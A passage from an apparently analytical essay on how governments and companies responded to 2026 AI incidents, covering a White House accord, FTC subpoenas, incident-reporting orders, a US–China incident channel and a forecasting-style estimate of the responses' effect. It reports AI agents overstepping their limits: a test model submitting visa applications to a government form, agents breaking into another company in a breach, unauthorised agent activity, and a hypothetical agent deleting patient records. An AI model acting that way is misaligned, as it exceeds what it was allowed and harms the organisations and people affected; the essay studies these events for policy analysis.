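On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

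The accord is not legally enforceable. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the models. Two companies could therefore comply while having very different things checked.

The incidents also may not have produced much new effort here. In June, before the breach, Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes that order to the models' cyber abilities and interprets the accord as a shift away from that approach, towards companies policing themselves. If that is right, the government's approach became lighter after the incidents. But the accord goes further than the order in one respect, because it covers training and a company's own controls as well as release.

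CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same January date. More than two months after the signing, the companies were still promising to do most of what they had agreed to.

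The accord seems to have influenced at least one company. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI mentioned the accord and not Altman's stronger pledge. A modest agreement can raise the standard for companies that were doing little, but it can also give a company that has promised more an easier standard to meet.

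### Incident reporting and the FTC

The government's quickest response followed one of the least harmful incidents. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. Nobody processed them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems. A day later the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, set up to coordinate AI policy, said that AI companies had to disclose and fix such incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this as the group's first "action" and says the visa incident spurred it.

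The link between Anthropic's disclosure and the order to report AI incidents is about as clear as such links get, but it is unclear how binding the order is. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called it a national security obligation but specified no penalties. On 17 October the task force's head, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

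Reporting could matter a great deal for warning shots, because people cannot learn from failures that companies keep to themselves, though it does not itself make a model safer. The visa case also suggests that the strength of a response depends partly on whom an incident affects. Twenty incomplete forms are much weaker evidence about alignment than 700 agents breaking into another company.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The subpoenas asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the FTC also planned to make executives testify. Unlike the accord, these demands are binding, but they only require companies to provide information and don't require them to change how they train models. The incidents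 clearly shaped the subpoenas, but Axios had reported in September that the FTC's wider investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

A consumer protection case would depend on whether a company misled or unfairly harmed people. Such a case could make it expensive to advertise safeguards that do not work, but it could also lead companies to promise and disclose less. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November could have both effects. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and OpenAI had itself been searching its records and telling more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A firm duty to report incidents would help, because a company that stayed quiet would also risk punishment.

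### A channel between the United States and China

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The channel's focus on incidents suggests that the summer's incidents influenced it, but the two governments also had older reasons to talk about AI.

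By 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the incident channel as a plan.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The US requirement depends on the same reporting rules that Clayton was still working out in October. The channel might stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. That would reduce the risk of war more than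 the risk of misaligned AI, and it would do little to slow an AI race.

### How much did the incidents change?

Institutions would have adopted some of these measures without any incident. Forecasters can count the measures' full effect when estimating how risky AI is now, but to estimate what the incidents caused, they have to subtract what would have happened anyway.

Suppose the measures together cut the risk of catastrophe by 10%, and there was a 70% chance that institutions would have adopted the same measures without the incidents, in response to more capable models. The expected cut without the incidents would then have been 7%. That leaves 90% of the original risk with the incidents and 93% without them, so the incidents reduced the risk by only about 3% (1 − 0.90/0.93).

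This is far below the 46% needed to offset the evidence that alignment is hard. With the same 70%, the measures would have to cut the risk by about 74% to reach 46%. For a failure that reveals little, like the hospital agent that deletes patient records, they would have to cut the risk by only about 35%. The same response could therefore reassure people who think the breach mainly showed that OpenAI had a badly secured test, but not people who saw it as misalignment.

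The 10% and the 70% are guesses. Still, voluntary audits, short pauses and an unfinished hotline seem unlikely to come close to 74%. The strongest counterargument is that five months is too soon to judge.

### What happened after other disasters

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that puts an issue on the agenda a "focusing event". Such events sometimes lead to strong laws. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued about oil-spill legislation for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the spill. The law made shipowners liable for much more of the damage and required new tankers to have double hulls. An assessment of the government's response five months after the spill would have missed this law.

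COVID-19 was a far larger disaster but drew a weaker response. Countries have barely coordinated on gain-of-function research and have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, even with fairly simple measures such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and disinfecting indoor air.

Nobody disputed what had caused the oil spill, and engineers already knew how to build double hulls, a partial remedy. The companies involved in the 2026 incidents also mostly admitted that their models were responsible, but engineers do not yet know how to align a very capable AI system. Better sandboxes and compulsory reporting are closer to double hulls, so a forecaster might reasonably expect laws on those first. However, two cases picked for their contrast cannot show how often disasters lead to a strong response.

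### Did forecasters change their minds?

The surveys and market prices discussed earlier all date from before July 2026, so they cannot show how estimates of catastrophe have changed since then. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes growing public concern about leading AI models. But people can become more concerned about AI without thinking extinction is more likely, and a single reading of public opinion would not show a change.

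The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel provides a good baseline, because its survey on major risks closed shortly before the breach. Asking the panelists the same questions again would show whether their answers had changed, but not why, since they had also learned in the meantime that Astra might have critical cyber abilities and seen the White House accord. They would have to give their reasons, as participants in the 2023 study did after the release of GPT-4. Daily prices from a busy prediction market could further help isolate the breach's effect, because AI hardly improves from one day to the next. Even then, a price change on the day of the news would reflect both what traders learned about AI and the response they expected.

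The change might also be too small to detect. The experts surveyed by McCaslin and colleagues expected to multiply their estimate of extinction risk by only 1.1 on average if a leading company's AI system behaved deceptively.
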